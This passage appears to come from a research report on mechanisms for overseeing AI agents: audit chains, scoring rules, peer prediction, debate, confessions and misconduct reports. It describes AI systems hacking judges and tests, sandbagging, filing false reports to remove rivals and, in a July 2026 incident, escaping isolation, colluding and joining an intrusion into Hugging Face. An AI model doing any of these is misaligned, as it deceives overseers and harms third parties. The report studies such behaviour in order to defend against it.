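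Each level added to a chain of auditors needs auditing too, but the chain has to stop somewhere, so nobody audits the top level. If every level must audit 40% of the work of the level below, the first level audits 40% of submissions, the second 16% and the third 6.4%. The total never exceeds 67 audits per 100 submissions, however long the chain. But the total cost has no limit if each audit costs more than 2.5 times as much as one at the level below. If the cost per audit triples from level to level, each new level adds 20% more spending than the last.

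In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studies a chain of guardians who have no ethical motives and monitor one another, where any two neighbours can make a corrupt deal to avoid a punishment. He finds that monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Arranging the guardians in a circle would leave none of them unmonitored, but it would also give each one indirect power over its own monitor.

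Rahman's more hopeful result requires a principal who keeps her promises and secrets and can make very large payments, and agents who do not collude. Making the monitor the owner would not remove the need for such a principal. In Rahman's example, a monitor who owned the firm would have to pay the worker for good work himself, so he would have no reason to verify the work once it was done.

An institution with limited rewards therefore needs someone at the end of the chain who will be honest without being audited. This could be a person with a professional conscience or someone who bears the loss when bad work gets through. The software firm's customers bear that loss, so the firm can use their complaints to check what its most senior reviewer approved.

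## Can agents be rewarded for honesty when nobody can check the answer?

A principal can reward honest reports by comparing them with the truth if it comes out later. Otherwise, the principal can only compare the agents' reports with one another. These comparisons can make honesty an equilibrium, but they also create equilibria in which nobody reports what they know.

### Scoring a stated probability

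Suppose the software firm asks its AI reviewer for the probability that a piece of code will fail in use, and later learns from customers whether it did. A proper scoring rule sets the reviewer's reward so that its expected reward is highest when it states the probability it actually believes. The best-known example, the Brier score, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the code fails and 0 if it works.

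If the reviewer believes the risk is 70% and states q, its average penalty is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

If the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), a reviewer who is 70% sure of an answer has an expected penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for hedging at 50%, and 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the penalty were the plain difference, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the reviewer would exaggerate.

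The firm can multiply a proper score by any positive number without weakening the reason to be honest, so it can raise the multiplier to reward effort. Suppose half of all submissions fail. A reviewer that reads nothing can say 50% each time, for an average penalty of 0.25. If reading the code lets it accurately say 90% or 10% instead, the average penalty falls by 0.16, to 0.09. If reading costs the reviewer 4, the firm has to multiply the score by more than 25 to make the work worthwhile.

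A scoring rule works less well when the report affects the outcome. If the firm holds back code that the reviewer calls risky, it never learns whether that code would have failed. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the related open question of what a principal should reward when stating a probability changes that probability.

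### Scoring one report against another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction for cases where the true answer never becomes known. It pays an agent according to how well its report predicts the reports of others, which differs from paying people to agree. In their example, good and bad products are equally common, and a buyer has a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still put the chance that the next buyer has a good one at 54%. If a review website paid her for matching the next review, she would hide her complaint.

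Under peer prediction, the website uses a buyer's review to calculate the probability that another buyer will report a good experience, then scores that probability against the other buyer's report. A bad review implies a 54% chance of a good report, while a good review implies 71%. If the first buyer had a bad experience, she believes the chance is 54%, so an honest review gives her an average Brier penalty of about 0.25 and a false one about 0.28. Miller and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a logarithmic score. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the website's calculation and expect the other buyer to be honest.

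When buyers report one after another, the last buyer has no later report to predict. If she might lie, the buyer before her has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first buyer. Miller and colleagues solve this by having the last three buyers report at the same time and scoring each one's report against another's in a ring. This removes the need for a trusted reviewer at the end, but the buyers must still expect one another to be honest.

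The website also has to know how common good products are and how experiences vary with quality. The method in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this requirement by also asking people to predict how others will answer. It favours answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Suppose 30% of engineers call a release unsafe, but on average they expected 20% to say so. "Unsafe" then scores better than "safe", although it is the minority view. However, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that the original version needs an infinite number of respondents to guarantee an honest equilibrium.

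### Two reviewers who cannot be checked

Bergemann and colleagues use peer prediction to control what agents do as well as what they say. Their example has two types of agent, H and L, and can be applied to two AI reviewers in the software firm. A reviewer is type L if it finds a flaw in a submission and type H if it finds none. Half of all submissions are sound, and for these both reviewers are type H. For each faulty submission, one reviewer, chosen at random, finds the flaw and the other finds nothing. The firm wants to release code only if both reviewers are type H, but each reviewer would rather approve everything.

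Out of 100 submissions, a given reviewer finds nothing wrong in 75, and in 50 of those the other reviewer also finds nothing wrong. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong (H) therefore believes the other is H with probability 2/3 and L with probability 1/3. A reviewer who finds a problem (L) believes the other is H with probability 1.

The firm scores each report by the beliefs that go with it. The score, a form of the Brier score, is twice the probability those beliefs give to the other reviewer's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the two probabilities. If both reviewers report H, each scores 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9. The same formula gives the other scores.

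| Own report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, an H reviewer expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from telling the truth and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from claiming to be L. An L reviewer earns 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from claiming to be H. Both types therefore do better by 2/9 if they are honest. To make reviewers follow its recommendations, the firm also deducts whatever a reviewer would gain from approving code and sets an unlimited penalty for any action it didn't recommend. It can then release all the sound code and none of the faulty code.

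Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can implement any feasible rule in this way if agents of different types hold different beliefs about the others, the designer knows those beliefs, and rewards and penalties have no limit. Similar beliefs produce similar scores, so the rewards and penalties must be larger to deter lying. If a reviewer in the example could gain up to 10 by lying, the firm would have to multiply the scores by 45. If the two types instead put the chance that the other reviewer is H at 67% and 66%, the firm would have to multiply them by 50,000.

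Large samples are easy to get in AI training, but it is hard to learn what agents believe. The firm could plant flaws and count how often both reviewers catch the same one, but those counts would help only if they matched the reviewers' beliefs.

### Equilibria without honesty

The scores in the table also allow an equilibrium in which the firm learns nothing about the quality of submissions. Suppose one reviewer always reports L and the other always reports H. Neither gains by switching alone, because the first reviewer's score would fall from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1. The firm then rejects every submission, however good.

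If both reviewers agreed always to report H, each would earn 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 for honesty, and the firm would release every faulty program. The agreement would have to be binding, because either reviewer could raise its score to 1 by switching to L.

Reviewers can keep guessing without any agreement between them. If one reviewer ignores the code and reports H at random with probability 5/6, the other earns 2/3 on average whatever it reports, so it gains nothing from reading the code. Honesty also earns 2/3 on average, so both reviewers are better off guessing if reading takes any effort. The coupled rewards that Bergemann and colleagues propose for biased agents have only one equilibrium, but they require a known relation between the agents' biases.

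Gao and colleagues show that the problem extends well beyond this example. They study mechanisms that don't require knowing how the agents' information is distributed, and their main example is students grading one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and formatting. If everyone grades by length, their grades agree, and a mechanism that uses only the grades can't detect that nobody has read the essays. They prove that for every such mechanism there are situations in which all the agents earn more by reporting a useless signal that takes little effort to obtain than by reporting the one the principal wants, which takes more effort.

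AI reviewers share many signals that take little effort to observe, such as the length of a program or the tone of its comments. It is unclear how people respond to peer prediction. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers.

### Why a few checks can be worth more

A principal can usually check some answers, even if checking them all is impractical. Gao and colleagues compare two ways to reward students for grading essays when a teaching assistant also grades a random share of them. Both reward students for matching the assistant on those essays. For the rest, one uses peer prediction and the other pays a flat reward. The flat reward ignores all the information in the other students' grades, yet it needs no more checks than peer prediction and often needs fewer.

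Suppose careful reading costs a student 1 per essay and earns 5 more than a glance when the assistant has graded the same essay. With a flat reward elsewhere, reading pays if 5p is at least 1, so the assistant has to grade 20% of the essays. Now suppose the teacher uses peer prediction for the rest. Students who all go by length agree more often than careful readers do, and this earns them, say, 1 more per unchecked essay. The class as a whole does better by reading only if

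5p ≥ 1 + (1 − p),

which means checking one essay in three. Persuading one student to start reading while the others still glance could take even more checks. If his grades then matched theirs so rarely that he lost 2 per unchecked essay, the assistant would have to grade 43%.

With the flat reward, each student's best choice also doesn't depend on what the others do, so students don't have to expect honesty from one another. The reformed pollution audits in Gujarat resembled this simpler scheme because they paid auditors for agreeing with back-checks rather than with one another.

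The proof covers every mechanism of this kind that Gao and colleagues knew of, under assumptions about the low-effort signal and the reward for matching a check. It counts only the checks and treats the rewards as free, which is reasonable for grades but not for wages. It also requires an assistant whose grades are right on average. When an AI system is more capable than anyone who could check it, the principal may have no such assistant.

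### Peer prediction among language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to this situation. Several language models answer the same question, and a separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another's. A model scores well if its answer makes the others' answers easier to predict:

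score = log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

If reading an answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, its author scores 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers it to 0.1, its author scores −0.69. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer, and the designer doesn't need to know what the models believe about each other.

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. The expert had 135 million parameters. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, across 120,000 pairs, restored most of the lost accuracy. Having a model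 judge answer quality directly restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. Three of the four copies had no instruction to deceive, so honest answers were in the majority. The researchers also scored the answers before this training began, so the model had no chance to learn how to exploit the expert.

Unexpectedly, direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction worked well even when the size gap exceeded 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the judge to a juror. A weak juror relies on testimony more than one who can solve the problem unaided, so an honest witness helps the weak juror more and a dishonest one does more damage.

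Peer prediction has produced uneven results. In a test that paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored the honest copy higher on 79% of questions when the expert had 360 million parameters, but on only 44%, worse than chance, when the expert had 3 billion. In another test, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter judge tracked the correctness of answers best, with a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.19 for peer prediction with its best expert. A principal who has a capable and trustworthy judge therefore has little reason to replace it with peer prediction. Peer-prediction scores rose with accuracy across mathematical topics (a correlation of 0.80) but fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge (−0.56).

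The method also needs enough of the participants to be honest. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies outscored honest ones once they made up half of the four participants. The method worked better with a smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is the equilibrium with the highest reward, but the proof assumes that each model has a single private answer to report. Models that share habits of phrasing could also make their answers easy to predict from one another, much as students could by agreeing on the length of an essay.

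### A weak monitor that sets a stronger agent's reward

A principal can also ask a weaker AI system about the stronger one's bias instead of about the right answer. Bergemann and colleagues model a monitor that cannot do the task but can detect the direction of the agent's bias, for example by reading its written reasoning.

Suppose an AI agent sets the temperature of a cold store. The right setting depends on the goods and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 degree. Only the agent can work it out, but it may prefer to run the store 0.3 degrees too warm. The monitor has a bias of its own and prefers 0.1 degrees too warm. Everyone's loss is the squared distance from the temperature they want. The owner can give the monitor three levels of power:

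- It can approve the agent's choice or replace it with a fixed 0.5 degrees.
- It can set the range of temperatures that the agent may choose from.
- It can set the agent's reward for each temperature.

The owner's average loss is as follows.

| Monitor's power | Agent prefers 0.3 degrees too warm | Agent is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.090 | 0 |
| Permitted range | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

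A monitor that can only approve or reject lets the biased agent act, although the owner would lose slightly less (0.083) with the fixed temperature. A monitor that sets the range caps the biased agent at 0.9 degrees, but also stops an unbiased agent from going below 0.2. A monitor that controls the reward deducts 0.4 per degree from the biased agent, which then chooses the temperature the monitor wants, 0.1 degrees too warm. The monitor always gains from more power, but the owner may not. In this example, approval is best for the owner if fewer than about 9% of agents are biased, the permitted range is best between 9% and 12%, and control of the reward is best above 12%.

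The owner can do better by limiting which reward schedules the monitor may choose. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu with one schedule for each possible bias of the agent. Each schedule cancels its intended bias, but also offers tempting rewards for two absurd temperatures, such as 1.8 and −0.8 degrees. If the monitor picks the right schedule, the agent sets the right temperature. If the monitor tries to get a warmer store by reporting the agent's bias as 0.2 instead of 0.3, the agent jumps to 1.8 degrees in a tenth of cases. The monitor loses 0.055 from those cases, which outweighs the 0.009 it gains from the rest, so it reports truthfully. To design the menu, the owner needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

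All of this requires the monitor to see the agent's bias exactly. An honest mistake triggers the same jump as a lie. If the monitor mistook a bias of 0.3 for 0.2, the owner's loss would rise from zero to 0.081, almost as much as if the temperature were always 0.5. An AI agent's written reasoning may not reveal its bias that precisely, or at all. Bergemann and colleagues prove their result but don't test it in an experiment, so the simpler forms of control may be safer until someone measures how accurately monitors read bias.

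### Debate between AI systems

Debate is another way to help a weak judge, but it sets the two agents against each other instead of rewarding them for predictable answers. One proposes an answer, the other criticises it, and each is rewarded for convincing the judge. The critic is meant to point out flaws the judge would have missed.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both solver and critic, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and received no training. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

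Without a critic, the solver learned to hack the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate may have been more stable partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for it and used only half of each batch to train the solver.

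The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they kept the critic from explaining complicated errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

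Other recent tests, which Kenton and colleagues review, are less favourable. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues (2026) tested debate without training and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who cannot check the answers would notice if a critic won every debate, but would find it much harder to tell whether an evenly matched debate was leading the judge to the truth.

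## Do appeals, confessions and misconduct reports reduce gaming or invite it?

The agents who do the work often have the best evidence of gaming, and an institution can ask them for it. In an appeal, an agent objects that a task or its scoring is faulty. In a confession, it admits its own gaming, and in a misconduct report, it accuses another agent. These channels reduce gaming if someone checks the claims and making a false claim leaves an agent worse off. Otherwise, agents can game the channels too. Researchers have tested confessions and misconduct reports with AI agents, but the appeals process below is an untested proposal.

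### Appeals against impossible tasks

Some tasks leave an agent no honest way to succeed. Suppose the software firm asks an AI agent to repair a function but forgets to include a file that the repair needs. The agent can either fail or store the test answers, and training that rewards only passed tests will teach it to store them. Faulty scoring can also cause this problem, as when a test requires a date format that isn't in the instructions.

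Under the proposal, the agent can stop and claim that the task is impossible or that its verifier (the program or AI model that scores the work) is wrong. It must attach evidence that is easy to check, such as a list of the files it received. If the instructions are ambiguous, it asks the one question that would resolve the ambiguity. It also states the probability that its appeal will succeed.

A different verifier decides the appeal, because the one that made the mistake would probably repeat it. Doubtful cases go up a chain of increasingly expensive verifiers that ends with a person. If the appeal succeeds, the firm corrects the task or the score. The firm also learns from successful appeals which of its tasks are broken. If nobody can tell who is right, the firm can mark the attempt as unresolved and leave it out of training. The verifier should compare the agent's evidence with the firm's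 own records, since an agent could delete a file and then report it missing.

The firm rewards the stated probability with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. This discourages exaggeration, but it doesn't stop agents from filing hopeless appeals. An agent that honestly states a probability p expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p). If a successful appeal is worth G to it, because it avoids a failing score, the expected gain is pG. With the penalty multiplied by m, appealing pays when

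G > m(1 − p).

If G and m are both 1, every appeal with any chance of success is worth filing. If the firm raises m to 4, an appeal is worth filing only when its chance of success is above 75%. The firm should also hide the stated probability from the verifier, because agents may otherwise overstate it to sound convincing.

An appeal also has to be worth more than the hack it replaces. In the audit example, with a gain of 10 and a fine of 40, a hack with a 10% chance of detection earns 5 on average, so an agent would appeal only if it expected to gain more than 5. A right of appeal therefore works best where audits have already made hacking unprofitable.

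### Agents that never appeal

An agent that never appeals never incurs the Brier penalty, so training could teach it to stay silent about broken tasks. The first of the proposal's two safeguards against this is the forced appeal. At a random point in a task, the firm makes the agent write an appeal and state the probability that it will succeed. The agent loses reward if it gives a high probability but had not appealed on its own.

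The agent can exploit this safeguard by stating a lower probability than it believes, which reduces its loss. Suppose the firm adds a penalty of 0.4 times the stated probability to the Brier score. An agent that believes its chance is 90% does best to state 70%. The firm can avoid this by examining the task itself and penalising silence only if the task turns out to be broken, whatever the agent wrote.

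For the second safeguard, the firm can plant impossible tasks of the kind that exposes reward hacking by coders, and penalise agents that don't appeal. Agents may learn to recognise these tasks and appeal only against them, so the firm still needs to force appeals at random points in ordinary tasks.

### Why confessions need a separate reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a request, the model received another message asking for a confession, which had to list the instructions the answer should have followed, say whether it had followed each one, and mention any doubts. A separate AI model scored the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score never affected the reward for the answer. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*,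 confession training made up 25% of the training.

Combining the reward for the code with the reward for the report could encourage either hacking or concealment. Suppose that in the software firm, honest code earns 8 and stored answers earn 10. A true confession might earn 3 on average and a true report of clean work only 1, because a judge can verify a specific admission more easily than a claim that nothing went wrong. If training credited these rewards to the code as well, hacking would earn 13 and honest work 9. The advantage of hacking would double from 2 to 4, and the agent might learn to hack in order to have something to confess.

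When the rewards are separate, the agent loses nothing by confessing. If the firm instead took back the 10 whenever the agent confessed, a hacking agent would earn 3 by confessing and 10 by staying silent, as long as nobody caught it.

The drawback of confessions is that training still rewards the hack. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

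If the firm used true confessions to lower the reward for the original act, training would favour hacks that the model later fails to recognise or describe as hacks, even if the firm still rewarded the confession itself. The newsletter similarly warns that monitoring tools may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. The firm could more safely use confessions to find and repair faulty tests, so that the hacks no longer earn any reward.

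### How often the trained model confessed

On average across OpenAI's tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it concealed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10% of them.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. The following results are from the five evaluations that tested for hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up.

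| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to 95.3%, and the article does not explain the remaining 4.7%. Among the cases in the table, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations, but also confessed in 21% of the cases where it had not hallucinated.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak AI judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, which often fooled the judge. As training continued, the judge caught fewer of these failures, but the model confessed to a growing share of them, eventually nearly 100%.

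Barak and colleagues explain this by the effort each kind of deception takes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a hack, so hacking earns more reward. But if the model can prove its hack to the judge more than 50% of the time, confessing honestly earns more than trying to fool the judge again. It is often easy for the model to show how it cheated, even when the task was very hard.

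This reasoning holds only if a judge can recognise misconduct once someone points it out. Commenters on the post by Barak and colleagues doubted that it would apply to faults people find hard to see. A model could learn to confess only what a human reader would have noticed anyway, and its claim that nothing else went wrong would be as hard to verify as the original work.

It is also unclear how much the training improved honesty. OpenAI did not repeat the word-count experiment without rewarding confessions, so the model might have confessed more often anyway. In the other tests, the model had an incentive to misbehave in its answers but no particular reason to lie about them afterwards. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. The training may therefore have made the model more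 thorough instead of more honest. That would still be useful, but a developer would learn little from it about how a model behaves when it has a reason to conceal something.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues reported results from a newer and somewhat better training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. The results were worse in a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model was told that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed confessions, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit.

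Barak and colleagues also gave AI monitors a model's confessions instead of its written reasoning. The confessions helped in some tests, but in many others the monitors did worse than those given the reasoning. They suggest that a model may answer the questions developers ask without revealing problems the developers never thought to ask about. However, confessions worked even when the model wrote down no reasoning.

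### When the verifier and the confession disagree

A confession is more useful when a verifier has examined the same work independently. Under the proposal for appeals, the verifier and the agent also report separately on whether the agent hacked the task, and a second, more careful verifier compares their reports.

| | The agent confesses to a hack | The agent reports no hack |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier finds a hack** | Check that both describe the same hack. If they do, reward the verifier and the confession. | Check the verifier's claim. If it is right, reward the verifier and penalise the confession. |
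| **The verifier finds no hack** | Check the confession. If it is true, reward it, penalise the verifier and add the hack to a list for future checks. | Accept the work, but audit a random sample closely. |

The agent also states the probability that the verifier will find the same hack. If it confesses to a hack that it expects the verifier to miss, the firm learns of a likely weakness in its checks. The agent earns the full reward only if it confesses every hack it used, because otherwise it could admit a trivial hack and hide a serious one.

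The two reports also let the firm estimate how many hacks both of them missed. Suppose the verifier finds 60 real hacks, the agents confess to 80, and 48 appear in both groups. The verifier found 60% of the confessed hacks. If it also found 60% of all hacks, there were 100. The two reports together include 92, so both missed 8. The number missed is higher if subtle hacks tend to escape both reports, which is why the firm still needs random audits when both are clean.

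Another drawback of confessions is that some are false. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes tests of whether models falsely admit to traits that nobody trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. On 40 questions for each of four traits, the open model Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

This difference matters most when hacks are rare. Suppose 5% of submissions contain hacks and agents confess to 90% of them. If agents also falsely confess in 20% of clean submissions, only 19% of confessions are true. If the false-confession rate is 2.5%, about 65% are true. A firm should measure this rate on work it knows is clean before deciding how many confessions to investigate.

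### False reports that remove rivals

An agent that reports a competitor may gain whether or not the report is true. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated environments:

- In the social media simulation, up to 64 agents advertised products and competed for votes from 64 simulated users.
- In the chatbot simulation, agents answered the same request in pairs, and five simulated users chose the better answer.
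- In the fishing simulation, up to 20 agents shared a lake that began with 3,000 fish and could run out if they caught too many.

Each simulation lasted 15 rounds and had rules of conduct, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Agents could report others for breaking the rules, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing in later rounds.

Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". In some runs, the bad agents were copies of a Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In others, the bad agents received a prompt that told them to win at all costs, hinted that they could misuse reports, or explicitly told them to misuse reports. The researchers tested these four kinds of bad agent in three environments, for a total of 12 settings.

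At first, the system removed any agent as soon as it was reported. The fine-tuned agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the social media and chatbot simulations, they also filed many more false reports, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained them to do this, and some wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly.

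In the fishing simulation, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was strategic, because an advertiser wins votes by removing any competitor, while a fisher gains most by removing those who overfish. This explanation fits the results, though adding competitors or showing agents more of their rivals' posts had no clear effect on false reports. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed false reports even in the fishing simulation, where most agents were gone within three rounds.

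An AI judge decided which agents had broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents and missed real violations more often than it flagged false ones. Some reports counted as false may therefore have been true.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
- Checked has a small AI verifier examine each report and removes the accused agent if the verifier finds a clear violation.
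- Backfire does the same but also removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. It adds up the reputations of everyone who reports an agent and calls the verifier only when the total reaches a threshold.
- EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each further false report costs more reputation than the last.

If an agent has filed v valid reports and f false ones, its reputation under RepVote is

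(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

New agents start with a reputation of 2/3, which is also the threshold, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces f, the number of false reports, with 3(1 + 2 + … + f), so the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. An agent with two valid and two false reports has a reputation of 4/7 (0.57) under RepVote and 4/14 (0.29) under EscRepVote.

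Escalating penalties make it much harder for an agent to build trust with true reports and then use it to file false ones. Under RepVote, an agent can restore its starting reputation with two valid reports for each false one. Under EscRepVote, which escalates the penalties, it needs 6 valid reports to make up for one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three. An agent that keeps its reputation at or above the threshold can file 100 false reports out of 300 under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

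Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it removed bad agents while keeping good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns below show the results for fine-tuned bad agents.

| Mechanism | Social media | Chatbot | Fishing | Worst of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
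| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It also needed less work from the verifier than Checked in 8 of them, because reports from agents with a poor reputation often triggered no check. Backfire came first in five settings, all with prompts that hinted at or demanded false reports. But in the chatbot simulation with fine-tuned agents, it did worse than chance. Backfire treats one honest mistake as harshly as deliberate abuse, and it can also remove honest reporters when the verifier makes an error. EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report.

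The exact scores are uncertain because Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting only eight times for the main comparison and four times when they tested other penalty sizes. With the same penalty and fine-tuned agents, EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the first set of social media runs and 3.40 in the second. Differences of that size between mechanisms may be partly due to chance.

EscRepVote could also silence honest agents in a system that runs for longer. If an agent makes mistakes at a steady rate, the formula eventually reduces its reputation towards zero. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a reputation of 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.22 after 200. A simulation of 15 rounds is too short to show the full effect. A firm that adopted the rule could let old mistakes expire, but this would also let dishonest agents recover.

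Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simplified and that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad. They did not test agents that attack the verifier directly, and their formulas for reputation leave out coordinated attacks. They changed only how the system weighs reports, not how it collects them or what penalties it imposes. They suggest trying compulsory reviews of randomly chosen agents, temporary suspensions instead of removal, and less weight for reports against direct rivals.

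### Paying human whistleblowers

Agents in these simulations could gain from a report only by getting rid of a rival, while some human institutions pay people to report misconduct. Under the False Claims Act in the United States, a person who successfully sues a company for defrauding the government usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government is a major customer and these rewards are often available, but only 14% in industries where they are not. This suggests that rewards lead to more reports, although health care also differs from those industries in other ways.

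Whistleblower rewards could also attract false claims. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, note that this has not been a major problem in several American programmes. In their model, rewards work only if courts are accurate enough and false reports carry strong enough penalties. Where whistleblowers risk severe retaliation, both the rewards and the penalties need to be larger.

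The software firm would face the same trade-off if it paid for reports of hacking. Suppose its verifier upholds 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones, and the firm pays 10 for each report it upholds and deducts 5 for each one it rejects. A true report then earns the reporter 7 on average, and a false one loses 3.5. But if an upheld report also removes a rival, and that is worth another 60 to the reporter, a false report gains 2.5 on average. Raising the deduction to 8 makes false reports unprofitable again, while a true report still earns 6.4 even for a reporter with no rival to remove.

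With a worse verifier, the firm has much less room to set the deduction. If the verifier upholds 30% of false reports, the deduction has to exceed 30 to deter them. A true report then earns a disinterested witness less than 2 on average, so an engineer who expects even mild retaliation from colleagues would do better to say nothing.

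## How can an institution stop its members from colluding?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skill in which tens of thousands of AI agents worked on separate tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

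The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and many had tasks that they probably could not solve as intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the codes that counted as answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject codes obtained by cheating. No such check existed, so the codes alone would have earned full marks.

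METR concludes that the intrusion "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR based its finding on an AI model's reading of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classed about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

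### What was missing at OpenAI

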